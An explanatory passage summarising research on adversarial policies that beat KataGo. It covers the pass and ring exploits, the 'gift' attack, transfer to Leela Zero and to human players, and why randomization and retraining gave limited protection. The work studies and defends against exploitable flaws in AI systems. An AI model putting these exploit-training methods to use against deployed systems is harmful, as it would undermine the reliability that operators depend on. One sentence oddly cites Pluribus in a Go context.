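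### Training an opponent against KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture stones by surrounding them. Nothing is hidden, so an unbeatable strategy exists in principle and doesn't need randomness. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for anyone to calculate that strategy or the best reply to a particular program.

KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses the network to look ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program.

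The attacking program trained by playing about a million games against copies of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. It first played weak early versions and moved to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When it looked ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

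The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost every game. They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and this attacker found a different flaw.

The new attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the same empty points repeatedly as information travels around the ring, which makes the ring look safer than it is.

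The attacker also beat the original KataGo without the passing rule. The table shows how often the attacker won when KataGo searched different numbers of positions per move.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the attacker won (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (no looking ahead) | 100 |
| 4,096 | 97 |
| 1 million | 82 |
| 10 million | 72 |

The last two figures come from 50 games each. KataGo is stronger than any human when it searches 128 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but in five positions that KataGo had misplayed, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion positions.

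These results give only a minimum for KataGo's exploitability, because a better attacker might win more often. Two perfect players who take turns going first would each win half their games. At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo's exploitability is therefore at least 47 and at most 50 percentage points.

The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player that human amateurs beat easily. Training it took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. Pluribus's results against professionals can't rule out a similar flaw that nobody has trained an opponent to find.

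### Transfer to other programs and to people

The ring attack also works on other Go programs, just as adversarial images often fool classifiers they weren't built for. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Even the best human players almost never beat either program.

The low percentages understate how vulnerable these programs are, because the attacker kept predicting their moves as if they were KataGo, whereas a human can adjust. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat Leela Zero and KataGo when each searched 100,000 positions per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on a public server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones. Other people have since used the method against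 several leading programs. Secret weights therefore offer only limited protection, as with image classifiers.

### Why random play didn't protect KataGo

KataGo already chooses its moves partly at random. After its search, it picks each move with a probability proportional to

N^(1/τ),

where N is the number of times the search examined that move or what could follow it, and τ is a temperature that controls how random the choice is. KataGo may also evaluate randomly rotated or reflected copies of the board.

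Wang and colleagues didn't test extra randomness as a defense, but their method suggests why it would not have helped much. When the attacker looked ahead, it drew KataGo's replies from the probabilities in KataGo's network, so it learned a strategy that works against most of KataGo's random choices. Attackers of randomized classifiers similarly look for a change that works on most draws. The attacker can also see each of KataGo's moves before replying, so the result of a draw doesn't stay secret as a poker hand does.

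Suppose only one move can save the ring, and 5 of the 4,096 visits in KataGo's search go to that move. At temperature τ = 1, KataGo picks it about 0.1 percent of the time. Raising the temperature helps little. Even if KataGo chose among 200 legal moves with equal probability, it would pick the right one only 0.5 percent of the time, and it would play terribly elsewhere.

### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed its training so that 0.08 percent of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new network, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. The table shows how often each attacker beat each network.

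| Attacker | KataGo before retraining (%) | KataGo after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 0 |
| Trained further | 56 | 47 |

The retrained network does better than the old one against both attackers, so choosing between the two networks at random could only have increased the defender's losses.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developer's continued retraining, which now included more positions. For the second, they retrained KataGo themselves in nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. The table shows how new attackers did against the resulting programs.

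| Network | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's retraining, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Developer's retraining, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91 |
| Developer's retraining, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81 |

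In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, playing as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that capture, and the attacker rescues a group that had seemed lost.

For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board through small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The transformer reached professional strength, but ring attacks beat it too, so the flaw isn't specific to one type of network. The researchers suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge positions that those copies don't create.

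Retraining made attacks harder. In the nine rounds, each new KataGo usually won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it had trained against, and it also beat the earlier attackers. But the separately trained attacker needed less than 5 percent as much computing as the network it beat, and the attacker from the last round needed 26 percent. KataGo learned to resist particular rings but did not reliably recognize new ones, whereas beginners can learn to avoid the ring attack after a short explanation.

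### Random strategies and random variation

Cepheus and KataGo both learned by playing against themselves, and both choose actions at random, but they arrived at their probabilities differently. Cepheus's training adjusted its probabilities throughout the game until even the best opposing strategy could gain almost nothing. KataGo randomizes only among moves that its network and search already favor, so the same misjudgment affects nearly every random choice.

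Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program picks all three options with equal probability, except that it always plays rock after a draw. An opponent who notices can play paper after each draw and win $1 every time. If the programmers make 30 percent of the moves after a draw random, the opponent still wins an average of 70 cents. Recalculating the probabilities to minimize what the opponent's best reply can win would reduce this to zero.

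For games too large to solve, researchers can approximate this by keeping a pool of strategies. They train a best reply to the current mixture, add it to the pool and recalculate the probabilities. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of programs may make Go programs more robust than self-play does, but would take more computation.

The strategies in the pool must have different weaknesses. In the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, the attacker from the last round could beat the KataGo versions from all nine rounds, even when KataGo searched many positions, so choosing one at random for each game would not have stopped it.
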